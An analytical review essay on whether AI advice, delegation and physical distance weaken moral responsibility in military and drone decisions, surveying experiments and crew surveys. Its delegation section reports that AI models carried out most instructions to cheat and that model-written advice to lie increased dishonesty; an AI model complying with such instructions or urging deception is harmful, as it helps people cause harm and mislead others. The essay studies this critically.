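*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then had to choose between five outcomes of an imaginary war. These ranged from all of the soldiers dying and all of the civilians living, with about 6 million deaths, to all of the civilians dying and all of the soldiers living,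 with about 4 million deaths. The three options in between divided the deaths between the two groups. This is a real moral conflict, because the cadets knew roughly how many people would die under each option and still had to decide whose lives to put first.

After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of them changed their answer. The median choice moved from the option that sacrificed most of the soldiers to the one that divided the deaths more evenly. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human adviser changed their answer after the first recommendation, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

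Unlike the Belgian experiments, this one had no group that made the decision without advice. Some cadets might have changed their answer just because the researchers asked again. This can't explain the whole result, because the changes overwhelmingly went in the direction of the advice. After the second recommendation, every cadet who changed their answer chose fewer civilian deaths.

But the cadets who followed the advice may not have changed their minds. One explained moving "to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death" (SIEMA was the adviser). The cadet seems to have treated the recommendation as an instruction about which goal to pursue. Military cadets may be especially likely to do this with an adviser that has been part of their command centre for months. However, cadets openly deferred to the adviser in few of their written explanations. In most, they cited the number of deaths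 or the duty to protect civilians.

Another problem is that every cadet heard the case for minimising total deaths first. Most had started nearer the end of the scale that protected civilians, so the second recommendation pushed them back towards their own view. Of the 30 who had moved, 16 returned to exactly where they began. They may have been recovering from bad advice more than following new advice. But about a third of all the cadets made a final choice that protected civilians more than their original one, which suggests that the second recommendation had some influence of its own. Giving half of the cadets the recommendations in reverse order would help separate these explanations.

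Some cadets said they didn't trust a computer's morals, and one wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness". Yet as a group, cadets advised by a robot shifted their judgments just as much as those advised by a person. Operators who say they distrust machines may still be influenced by them, especially when the machine gives a reason they already respect.

*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) studied less stark choices. In one scenario, described in *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023), a hostile drone that may be carrying a bomb is heading for a stadium. Defenders can bring it down only over a populated area, so someone has to choose where it will crash. In other scenarios, which involved search and rescue, the options differed in how many people they could be expected to help and in the chance of helping anyone. For example,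 an operator might have to choose between an option that would certainly save a few people and one that would probably save nobody but might save many.

Participants worked under time pressure with either an AI or a human expert, which either gave advice or made a decision that participants could veto. They accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's, and became more likely to do so as they completed more missions. They thought the AI was more capable but the human more morally trustworthy. Apparently they saw the task mainly as one of calculation, which may explain why the AI had an advantage here but not in Tossell's study, where the arithmetic was trivial.

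The researchers had tested the recommendations beforehand to make sure that none of them looked clearly wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether these participants would have accepted bad moral advice just as readily.

Tossell and colleagues' cadets had nothing to identify, so uncertainty about what they saw can't explain why advice changed their choices. They may have been unsure how to weigh soldiers against civilians. About 61 per cent began with one of the three compromise options, which fits this explanation, but someone can also be certain that a compromise is right. The researchers could test the explanation by asking cadets how torn they feel before advising them. If the cadets who feel most torn change their choices most, moral advice works much like advice about a blurred photograph. If confident cadets change theirs just as much, they are probably deferring to the adviser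 or treating its advice as an order.

Christen and colleagues propose a way to keep such decisions in human hands. The operator would decide first, and the AI would object only if it detected signs of stress or a clearly wrong decision. In their example, an AI recommends a park as the crash site because few people are usually there, but it has no information about the kindergarten garden party taking place in the park. An operator who looked at the park before hearing the recommendation might notice the children. But operators who decide first can still change their decision when the AI objects. All of Holbrook's participants had committed to an answer before the robot disagreed, and most of them still changed it. The proposed system would interrupt less often than that robot did, so operators might take each objection even more seriously, including the mistaken ones.

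## Do people feel less responsible, and do they act worse for it?

Cummings's moral buffer is dangerous only if operators feel less responsible when a machine helps them and accept more harm as a result. There is good evidence that machines can make people feel less responsible, especially when people have little left to do. The evidence that this feeling makes people behave worse is much weaker, and few researchers have measured both the feeling and the behavior in the same people.

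### Pressing a button the autopilot has set up

In the flight simulation run by Berberian and colleagues, participants' sense of agency seemed to fall with each step of automation. In three of the settings, participants still engaged the new heading themselves, with the same physical button press. But they felt less that they had caused the manoeuvre when the autopilot had chosen the heading, and less again when it had also dialled the heading in. An operator who still makes the final button press may therefore lose some of the sense of agency.

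The fully automatic setting is harder to compare with the others because participants pressed nothing, so they estimated the delay from a light and a sound instead of from their own action. Participants did only nine trials at each setting. Automation made no significant difference to their estimates at the shortest of the three real delays, 750 milliseconds.

Berberian and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.84 between the delay estimates and the ratings of causation, and they think this supports using delay estimates to measure agency. But they calculated each person's correlation from four points, one for each setting. Two measures that respond to automation will correlate strongly in such a test, even if they measure different things.

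A simple explanation for the fall in the ratings is that participants really did cause less of the manoeuvre, so feeling less responsible isn't always a mistake or an excuse. It would be stranger, and perhaps more worrying, if someone who had only watched an autopilot felt that he had steered. Berberian and colleagues left open whether a stronger sense of agency improves performance.

### A delivery drone and a single button

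In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software narrows a person's options. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone on ten flights. On each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. One group could choose any of six actions. For the other groups, software greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

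The correct action was available on every flight except the last, when every action led to a crash. The researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they were on a seven-point scale.

Only the people left with a single action felt less responsible. They also felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an earlier experiment in which the sense of agency rose steadily with the number of options.

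The people with one action were also the only ones who decided more accurately on the first nine flights, since the one button they could press was always right. Cutting the options from six to two didn't significantly improve accuracy, which is more surprising because someone guessing would go from being right one time in six to one time in two. The software removed the worst options first, so it may mostly have removed actions that people would have rejected anyway and left the wrong action they were more likely to choose.

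If designers leave the overseer only one action, they get the software's accuracy, but the overseer adds almost nothing and no longer feels responsible. If they leave a real choice, the overseer feels responsible but may make mistakes the software would have prevented. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight when the only design that improves safety also removes the overseer's responsibility. But their software made no mistakes on those nine flights, and a human is most useful when the software is wrong.

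Nobody could have prevented the crash on the last flight, whatever they pressed, but people with six useless actions felt more responsible than people with one. Felt responsibility can therefore depend on how much choice people appear to have. A designer could make operators feel more responsible by giving them extra buttons that make no difference, and the operators might then blame themselves for accidents they couldn't have avoided. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say that they shouldn't satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

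By the logic of this experiment, an operator who can only approve or reject a strike has two meaningful options and might still feel fully responsible, because rejecting the strike spares whoever is under it, at least for now. In the group with one action, by contrast, rejecting every action couldn't save the delivery drone, and people did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions.

### Orders to give electric shocks

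The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar studies orders from people rather than recommendations from software, but her participants actually hurt someone. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), pairs of men took turns giving each other painful shocks. In one condition, the man at the keyboard chose freely whether to give each shock. In the other, an experimenter stood beside him and told him each time whether to do it. He earned five euro cents per shock in both conditions. After each key press, he estimated the delay between the press and a tone.

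Civilian students gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they followed orders, which suggests that they felt more agency. Junior cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy showed no significant difference. A second experiment also found no significant difference in a new group of junior cadets or in a group of privates. Senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years, gave shorter estimates when they chose freely, as the civilians had.

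Caspar and colleagues suggest that regularly taking orders makes even free choices feel like obedience, and that officers regain their sense of agency because their training teaches them to be accountable. This is an attractive idea, because it would mean that armies could train drone operators to resist a moral buffer. But the experiment doesn't give it much support:

- The junior cadets in the first experiment were at the very beginning of their training, so they had hardly had time for military life to change them.
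- The researchers measured each estimate against the same man's average. This removes most of the differences between people, so a cadet who felt strongly in control in both conditions could look much like one who felt weakly in control in both.
- They compared different people at each stage instead of following the same cadets for five years. They did find that junior cadets who later left had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed. This makes it less likely that the senior cadets were just the ones who had started with more.

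This result may also explain why Belgian cadets' delay estimates didn't change when a machine advised them. If delay estimates can't distinguish a free choice from a direct order in junior cadets, they probably can't detect the smaller difference between deciding alone and deciding with a recommendation.

None of this shows whether people with a weaker sense of agency behave worse. Caspar and colleagues wanted to know whether a strong sense of agency helps people refuse bad orders, but almost nobody refused one. The experimenter also decided how many shocks the men gave under orders, so the men had little chance to behave worse than they were told to.

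A later experiment has the same limitation, but it lets us compare how responsible people felt with what they did when they were free. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, scanned the brains of 25 people as they gave shocks. Under orders, their responsibility ratings fell by nearly two thirds, while their delay estimates barely changed. When free to choose, they gave an average of 26 out of a possible 48 shocks, for five pence each, though individual totals ranged from one to 48. Under orders, they were told to give 24. People therefore shocked their partners about as often when they felt highly responsible as when they were following orders. The shocks were mild and the partners had agreed to them, but feeling responsible clearly isn't enough to stop people from causing pain for a small payment.

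In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), who had military drones in mind, asked participants to order either a person or a simple robot to shock a victim. Participants' sense of agency was about the same in both cases. A brain response linked to seeing someone in pain was stronger when the robot carried out the order, the opposite of what we'd expect if the robot made the victim's pain feel more remote. The researchers had thought that people might share responsibility with another human but not with a robot. In *Only giving orders?*, an earlier study by Caspar's group, commanders also showed a weaker sense of agency than people who acted for themselves. Much of what Cummings attributes to interfaces may therefore happen whenever someone else carries out the act.

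### Telling a machine to cheat

The robot in that experiment was a delegate, since it carried out a person's decision, whereas a recommendation system is an adviser. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reviewed the evidence on both roles. They were more worried about delegates, because delegates let people profit from bad behaviour while feeling good about themselves.

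When a machine advises people, the moral question is whether they accept something they would otherwise have refused, as a drone operator might when considering a recommended strike. A commander who tells software to find as many targets as possible is delegating instead, which raises the question of whether people ask a machine for something they wouldn't have done themselves.

The best-known evidence on delegation comes from 13 experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, in one of three ways:

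- Some wrote explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a two. About 75 per cent of them were honest.
- Some chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program. About 50 per cent chose the honest set.
- Some set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they cheated at much the same rates.

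The researchers think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out the lie. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the study published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan compares this to sending a drone into a shop to "get me that item" instead of stealing it yourself. Her co-author Nils Köbis mentions follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann in which people were less likely to misuse a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit".

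The figure of 15 per cent probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only one as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had about a 14 per cent chance of counting as honest. The researchers found the same general pattern when they looked at how much people overstated their rolls, so the dial does seem to have encouraged cheating. But some people who chose a middle setting may not have thought of it as lying. The stakes were also tiny, because the ten rolls added up to 35 and nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating.

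The fall from 95 to 75 per cent is harder to explain. People who wrote explicit rules had to state exactly how the program should lie, so they couldn't use a vague instruction as an excuse, and the researchers hadn't expected them to cheat more. The fall also fits badly with de Melo's finding that people who decide in advance tend to be fairer.

We can't tell from these experiments whether people cheated because they felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked about many moral emotions afterwards but found no clear pattern in the answers. The idea that delegation makes cheating morally easier is a plausible explanation of what people did, but the researchers didn't observe it directly.

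The results depend little on whether people delegate to a machine or to another person. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked human and machine agents to cheat on the die rolls about equally often. In a similar experiment on taxes, people told machines to declare 83 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85 per cent.

Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Older AI models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60 to 95 per cent.

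This suggests that automation could increase harm without changing how responsible anyone feels. If a commander gives a bad order to ten soldiers, some of them may refuse. If he gives it to software that always complies, the harm increases even if he feels just as responsible. Better warnings on his screen might not help much, but software that refuses such orders might.

### Dishonest advice

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) studied advice, which is closer to what a drone operator receives. The 1,817 participants rolled a die in private and reported the result for money. Most first read a short text encouraging either honesty or lying, written by either a person or GPT-J, an early language model.

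Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People without advice reported 3.98 on average, and those who read AI advice to lie reported 4.59, about twice the overstatement. Human advice to lie had almost the same effect (4.58). Telling people whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no difference.

Advice to be honest had no significant effect. This is discouraging for Arkin's hope that a machine could restrain soldiers, but the advice gave people no new information, because they already knew they were supposed to report the real number. A warning that there is a school beside the target would give soldiers new information, and they don't usually earn more for ignoring it.

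Leib and colleagues then asked participants how they would divide responsibility for the report between themselves and their adviser, from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's). Among participants who knew whether a human or an AI had written the advice, the average was about 28, and it hardly differed between the two. People who thought lying was more justifiable or more common reported higher rolls, but people who gave the adviser a larger share of the responsibility did not. This is evidence against the idea that people lie because they can pass responsibility to an adviser.

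Dishonest advice made lying seem more justifiable and more common. When the researchers took all of these ratings into account, the estimated effect of dishonest advice fell by about a third. This suggests such advice may work partly by giving people an excuse or making them think lying is common. An operator could likewise come to think a strike is acceptable because the software recommended it, while still believing that the decision is entirely his.

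### Giving a moral decision away

Some people would rather not make a hard moral decision. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) offered participants a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. Participants could decide for themselves or hand over the decision. In the first study, of 800 people, 17 per cent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 per cent when it was another person. In a second, much larger study in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent.

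People who delegated felt less responsible than those who decided for themselves, by about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The difference was about a quarter of a point larger when they delegated to an AI. But they had chosen to delegate and had really given the decision away, so it would be odd if they felt just as responsible. Neither donation was wrong, so we also can't tell from the experiment whether they behaved worse.

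Hüholt and Szech think that people delegate to AI partly to avoid responsibility, but the reasons people gave in the first study don't support this very well. Of those who delegated to an AI, 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44 per cent of those who delegated to a person. Many more people chose the AI, however, so these percentages represent 13 people and 12 people. Most of the difference in how many chose each delegate came from people who said the delegate would make a better decision, a reason given by 30 of those who chose the AI and only one of those who chose a person.

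People may not have given their real reasons. In the second study, people who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5). Hüholt and Szech suggest that people talk themselves into trusting the AI when they have a real burden to escape. The difference is small, but it's a reason to be cautious when operators say they defer to software because it is accurate.

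In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied a choice that gave people a chance to be selfish, rather than one that was difficult. People divided $10 between themselves and someone else. They could involve ChatGPT in the decision and have it carry out the transfer, although this took much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave away less than those who didn't. People who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it.

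This result fits the idea of a moral buffer better than most of the other evidence does. But people chose whether to involve ChatGPT, so those who already planned to keep more may have been the ones who chose to use it. Tontrup and Sprigman found that generally generous people used it more often than selfish people did, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Measuring both in the same people

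In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) randomly assigned people to conditions and measured how responsible they felt and how selfishly they acted. A fair option paid everyone €10, while a selfish option paid the person deciding €12 and left a recipient with €2. People decided alone, with a second person, or with a computer that chose the selfish option as often as an earlier participant had. In shared decisions, the selfish option took effect only if both chose it.

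People who shared the decision with another person rated themselves 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who decided alone. Sharing it with a computer had a similar effect, a drop of about 16 points. Selfish choices were somewhat more common when people shared the decision, especially with another human, but the differences weren't statistically significant. People who shared the decision also didn't feel significantly less guilty.

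The experiment therefore gives some evidence against the idea that people behave worse whenever they feel less responsible. It can't rule out a moderate effect, since only about 61 people made decisions in each condition. By a rough calculation, the share of selfish choices would have had to rise by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. An earlier experiment that Kirchkamp and Strobel cite found a much larger rise, from 26 per cent when people decided alone to 65 per cent when two people decided together, but it had even fewer participants.

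Later researchers have sometimes overstated the result. Hüholt and Szech cite it as evidence that sharing a decision with AI makes people more selfish, but both the 2017 conference version and the 2018 version of the paper report only a small and insignificant effect on choices. The conference version (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) also reported that having a machine instead of a human as a partner strongly affected perceived responsibility, while the 2018 version reports no such effect overall.

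The Belgian cadets also gave both kinds of evidence. They felt less responsible with a machine's help but did not clearly make worse choices. Neither team's main analysis tests whether the people who felt least responsible made the worst choices. Leib and colleagues came closest to testing this and found no connection.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) measured people's choices instead of using ratings. They varied how much each person's decisions mattered for training an algorithm, and people made more selfish choices when responsibility was shared more widely. This is better evidence that responsibility affects conduct, because the researchers varied responsibility themselves. But they did so by changing how much influence people really had, whereas an operator who approves a recommended strike has as much influence over whether it happens as one who chose the target himself.

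Responsibility ratings are a doubtful guide to conduct, partly because people usually give them after they have acted. Faas's participants had just watched a drone crash, and Leib's had already reported their die rolls. People who have just acted selfishly have a reason to play down their responsibility, so a low rating could be a result of bad behaviour instead of a cause. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked about responsibility before people learned the outcome, so a bad outcome couldn't influence the answers, but people had already made their choices.

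A rating of felt responsibility might be more informative about the next decision than about the last one. Salatino and colleagues collected a rating after every decision in their experiment on time pressure, so their data could already show whether participants who had just given an unusually low rating were more likely to attack when the next scenario put civilians at risk. To find out whether the feeling itself matters, researchers could give two groups of operators the same advice and the same control, but remind only one group before each decision that the choice is theirs. If the reminder made operators feel more responsible but didn't change their choices, armies would have little reason to expect that increasing felt responsibility would reduce civilian deaths.

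## Drone crews: does distance make killing easier?

Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, drone crews kill people, often from thousands of miles away and always through a screen, so they are an obvious group to study for evidence of Cummings's moral buffer. Researchers have learned a fair amount about how crews feel after a strike, but much less about whether crews decide differently from people who fight at closer range.

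### How a crew decides to strike

Most of this research concerns the Predator and the Reaper, large armed drones that are each flown by a crew of two. The pilot controls the aircraft and releases its weapons, while the sensor operator runs the camera. *Distance in War* (Campo, 2015) describes how they carry out a strike. The pilot gets details of the target from the unit that wants the strike, plans the attack and gets final permission, while the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and looks for anyone or anything nearby that the explosion might harm. The pilot then moves into position and fires, and the sensor operator may guide the weapon with a laser. Both watch it hit, and afterwards they may zoom in on the body to report the damage.

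A drone crew seldom decides alone to kill someone. An intelligence coordinator works with the crew, imagery analysts study the video, and a commander authorizes the strike, often with advice from a military lawyer. The crew can object to the strike or delay it.

Crews spend far more time watching than firing. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, estimate that a full-time operator sees 30 to 50 hours of live battlefield video a week. A crew may follow one man for days and see him with his family before attacking him.

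In the procedure Campo describes, people find the target, assess it and approve the strike. The main automated step comes at the end, when a guided missile steers towards the laser spot. Software can now also label vehicles and people in drone video. Some small attack drones, including ones used in Ukraine, can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked (terminal guidance). Most of the surveys of crews predate the wide use of these tools, so they are mainly evidence about the effects of distance.

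### Ladybirds and the case that distance makes killing easier

The best-known argument that distance makes killing easier comes from *On Killing*, a book by the former US Army officer Dave Grossman. He argues that people are naturally reluctant to kill and that this reluctance weakens with distance. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing On Killing Remotely* (2022) traces the idea to S.L.A. Marshall's 1947 claim that fewer than a quarter of soldiers fired their weapons in combat. Critics have accused Marshall of making up interviews, but the reviewer thinks later work has generally supported the claim that people are reluctant to kill.

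According to a passage on the blog Isegoria, refusals to fire are "extraordinarily rare" among artillery and high-altitude bomber crews, who attack from far away. But these crews also work in teams, so others would see a gunner refuse, while a rifleman who doesn't shoot may go unnoticed. The rifleman may also be taking cover from enemy fire. Ranking weapons by distance therefore also partly ranks them by supervision and danger.

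Some critics of drones think that crews have entirely lost their reluctance to kill. Campo quotes the philosopher Laurie Calhoun, who sees no empirical difference between a drone crew's work and playing a video game. He also cites Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est, who suggest that "cubicle warriors" may not be fully aware that the blips on their screens are people. Campo replies that these writers were mostly guessing.

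The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues (2017) used ladybirds to test how distance affects killing. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the experiment. The researchers showed 317 students a fake machine that appeared to grind up any ladybird dropped into it. No ladybirds died. They gave each student ten ladybirds in clear capsules and told them to kill at least two, but allowed them to kill all ten. One group sat two feet from the machine. The rest were in a different room and saw and heard it over a video link. The researchers told half of the remote group that the machine was in the same building, and the other half that it was on the far side of the country.

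Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than students who operated it remotely. Believing the machine was across the country made no significant further difference. Rutchick's team concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance.

This is cleaner evidence about distance than anything from real crews, because every group used the same machine and none got advice from it. It also suggests that live video doesn't fully make up for distance. Pacific Standard doesn't report how large the difference was, though, and it matters whether remote students killed one more ladybird or five.

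The result applies only partly to drones. The experiment compared killing something two feet away with killing it by video, but the alternative to a drone is usually a pilot high above the target or a gunner miles from it, both of whom already kill from a distance. Since extra distance made no significant difference to the students, the experiment gives little reason to expect that a crew in Nevada will kill more readily than a pilot over Afghanistan.

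The ladybirds also weren't threatening anyone. Sparing them only made the test of the machine slightly worse, whereas a crew that holds fire may leave soldiers on the ground under attack. The experiment measured how reluctant students were to kill something harmless, which is different from how operators weigh one group's lives against another's.

### Does watching someone make it harder to kill him?

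Peter Lee, who used his interviews with British Reaper crews to answer Bandura, thinks drones have broken the old link between physical and psychological distance. *The Distance Paradox* argues that both distances grew together for centuries as weapons gained range, until drone cameras gave crews an intimate view of people far away. On this account, watching a target for a long time makes crews see the target as human again.

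Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes a crew member who had killed from both conventional aircraft and the Reaper. "The body's reactions are the same – it surprised me," he said, describing a dry mouth and a sick feeling in the stomach. The comparison is useful because the same person did both, but it relies on one person's memory. Another of Lee's interviewees, a sensor operator, had to watch a prisoner being beheaded and could do nothing to stop it.

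Campo, a US Air Force officer who had flown both the F-16 and armed drones, provided a better test by interviewing 111 drone crew members from thirteen squadrons, all of whom had killed someone remotely. If watching a target makes killing harder, those who had watched one for a long time should have reacted more strongly. Campo's thesis reports no appreciable difference between them and the others. High-definition video made no difference either. Crews reacted most when friendly troops were in danger, or when a strike harmed civilians or nearly did.

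These results count against the simple version of Lee's argument. Crews seem to care more about who might be hurt than about how long or how clearly they have seen the target. But Campo interviewed only people who had carried out at least one strike. If watching a man for a week led some people to refuse or leave the job before they had ever killed, his sample would not include them.

Nearly three quarters of the drone crew members Campo interviewed reported an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third reported a negative one. Nearly a quarter had both positive and negative feelings about the same strike, typically because they had helped soldiers on the ground by killing someone. Ten per cent of former fighter and bomber pilots reported negative emotions, compared with 44 per cent of former transport or reconnaissance pilots, although Campo found no statistically significant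 differences between backgrounds.

Every drone crew member Campo interviewed rejected the comparison with video games. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since few people would tell a fellow officer that killing felt like a game. Campo also admits that he had no comparable data on snipers or pilots of manned aircraft, so he couldn't say whether drone crews were more or less engaged than those groups.

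Twenty-two people in Campo's study, about a fifth of the total, described being told to strike when something "did not feel right" about the target or its surroundings. They looked into it and then recommended or demanded something other than an immediate attack. All of them believed that following the order straight away would almost certainly have caused civilian casualties or other unintended damage. Campo argues that we shouldn't expect accounts like these if killing from a distance is easy.

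The stories show that crews can resist pressure to fire. But nobody checked whether civilians would have died, and Campo's question prompted people to describe strikes they were glad they had stopped, so the answers can't show how many wrong strikes went ahead because nothing felt wrong. The crews' doubts were also mostly about whether the strike was a mistake, and someone who takes great care not to kill a civilian can still find it easy to kill a fighter.

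Distance may even have helped the crew. Nobody was shooting at them, so they could wait, which is the advantage Arkin claims for robots. Soldiers under fire on the ground might have had the same doubts but less time to act on them.

Only four per cent of the crew members, four or five people, told Campo that they had taken steps to avoid killing, and half of those had hidden this from their superiors.

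### Post-traumatic stress and moral injury

Surveys of mental health cover many more people than Campo's interviews, but they are further from the question of how crews decide.

Chappelle and colleagues anonymously surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, about half of those they invited. Forty-seven, or 4.3 per cent, reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The researchers compare this with 10 to 18 per cent of military personnel returning from deployment. They also note that fewer than 1 per cent of drone operators have a PTSD diagnosis in their medical records, so many with symptoms may never be diagnosed.

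In a follow-up, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), 6.15 per cent of 715 crew members met the criteria. This doesn't show that PTSD symptoms had become more common, because the later survey used a newer questionnaire and included only people who had seen at least one traumatic event.

*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) is the largest comparison of drone operators with other soldiers. It used the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 per cent of the operators and 6.87 per cent of the others. Part of the gap arose because operators were younger, had higher aptitude scores and had served for less time. After adjusting for these and other differences, the researchers still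 found that the rate of diagnosis was 34 per cent lower among operators.

Nelson and colleagues think it plausible that repeated exposure through a screen dulls the emotional impact, but they suggest that the Army may select resilient people for the job, or that operators may hide symptoms to keep it. A simpler possibility is that most operators aren't in danger of being killed themselves. Chappelle, who studied Air Force crews for years, told Live Science's *Drone Wars* that he hadn't seen or heard of anyone becoming desensitised. The Army figures are also weak evidence about the effects of killing in particular, because many Army drones carry no weapons.

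Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) misreport this study in their review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*. They say it found PTSD in 8.2 per cent of operators, more than twice the figure Nelson and colleagues found. They also cite it for a difference in burnout between crews who strike and crews who only watch, but the study didn't measure burnout or separate the two groups.

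The review usefully distinguishes fear from guilt. The PTSD diagnosis was designed largely around people who had been in danger. An operator who was never in danger may instead suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress over having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something he believes was wrong.

In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) studied moral injury in about 370 drone personnel but didn't report how common it was. They compared sixteen kinds of event that people might see on screen, and moral injury was most strongly related to those that involved non-combatants or left people feeling responsible. Overall exposure to these events was about twice as strongly related to moral injury as support from colleagues and leaders was.

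Some of that relationship probably comes from the questionnaire's design. It is meant to identify people who have been exposed to things they considered wrong, so someone who has watched a civilian die will tend to score higher even if he is coping well.

The 2019 survey found a similar pattern with PTSD symptoms, which were more likely among people who had more often felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. This is a problem for any version of the moral buffer in which distance completely removes the feeling of responsibility. But distress can make people blame themselves more when they look back, so we can't tell whether the feeling of responsibility or the symptoms came first.

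None of this shows whether the crews made good decisions. The 2019 survey also found more symptoms among people who had more often seen the enemy kill civilians, deaths that their own decisions had not caused. An operator can be distressed after a justified strike or untroubled after a reckless one. One of Campo's interviewees said he would rather not kill anyone, but added, "I'll do it if required, but won't ask for it." That kind of reluctance might not save anyone. To measure decisions, researchers would have to compare how often drone crews and other aircrew call off strikes, or how many civilians they kill, on similar missions.

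### Crews who strike and crews who only watch

There is surprisingly weak evidence that crews who fire weapons are worse off than those who only watch. We would expect them to be worse off if killing is what distresses people.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports on a survey of more than 800 Air Force personnel between 2009 and 2011. High stress affected 48 per cent of sensor operators on the Global Hawk, which is unarmed, compared with 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots and 41 per cent of Predator and Reaper sensor operators, who help to aim the weapons. Respondents' symptoms had more to do with long and erratic schedules than with combat. An earlier survey that Chappelle and colleagues cite found high exhaustion in 14 to 26 per cent of 296 operators, and high cynicism about their work in 7 to 17 per cent.

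Stress of this kind isn't the same as guilt, but a study of broader distress also found mixed results. In *Psychological and Spiritual Factors Affecting Well-Being Among Military Personnel*, Bufford, Frise and colleagues (2023) classed 26.6 per cent of 354 drone personnel as distressed and the rest as healthy. The distressed group had more pilots who carried out strikes, but it also had more imagery analysts, who don't fire weapons, and fewer sensor operators. The strongest predictors of distress were a lack of meaning and feeling overextended at work.

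Tennies (2019) likewise estimates that almost a quarter of intelligence analysts have mental health injuries. Analysts may suffer because they see terrible things and can't intervene, like Lee's sensor operator. They may also feel responsible for the death of a man they identified, even though someone else pressed the button. These explanations have different implications for the moral buffer, and the surveys can't separate them.

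Watching a war on a screen doesn't always harm people's mental health. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) tested 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had viewed battlefield scenes, and found average depression and anxiety scores well below the levels that suggest a disorder. Even in so small a group, several operators could have been seriously unwell despite the low averages.

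Overwork might affect decisions more than distance does. People too busy to check a machine's advice may follow it when it is wrong, and an exhausted crew at the end of a night shift could well do the same. If so, an air force might prevent more bad strikes by hiring enough crews than by redesigning their screens.

### When software joins the crew

Rutchick's experiment varied distance but not advice, while the experiments with cadets and students in simulated drone tasks varied advice but not distance. The surveys of crews varied neither in a controlled way, so they can't show how distance and advice interact.

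Combining distance with automation could be worse than either alone. A crew that has watched a man for three days may know that he is a farmer, and can object when someone calls him a fighter. Software that finds and labels targets within seconds might remove the need for those three days. Crews would then be just as far away but do much less of the watching that is supposed to make up for the distance. However, Campo found that longer tracking made little difference to how crews felt, so they would mainly lose information about the target.

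A pilot who steers a small drone by hand can turn away if a child runs into view in the last few seconds. With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself once the pilot has picked the target, and he may then lose the video link or stop paying attention. If the design still lets him call off the attack, whether he does so is up to him.

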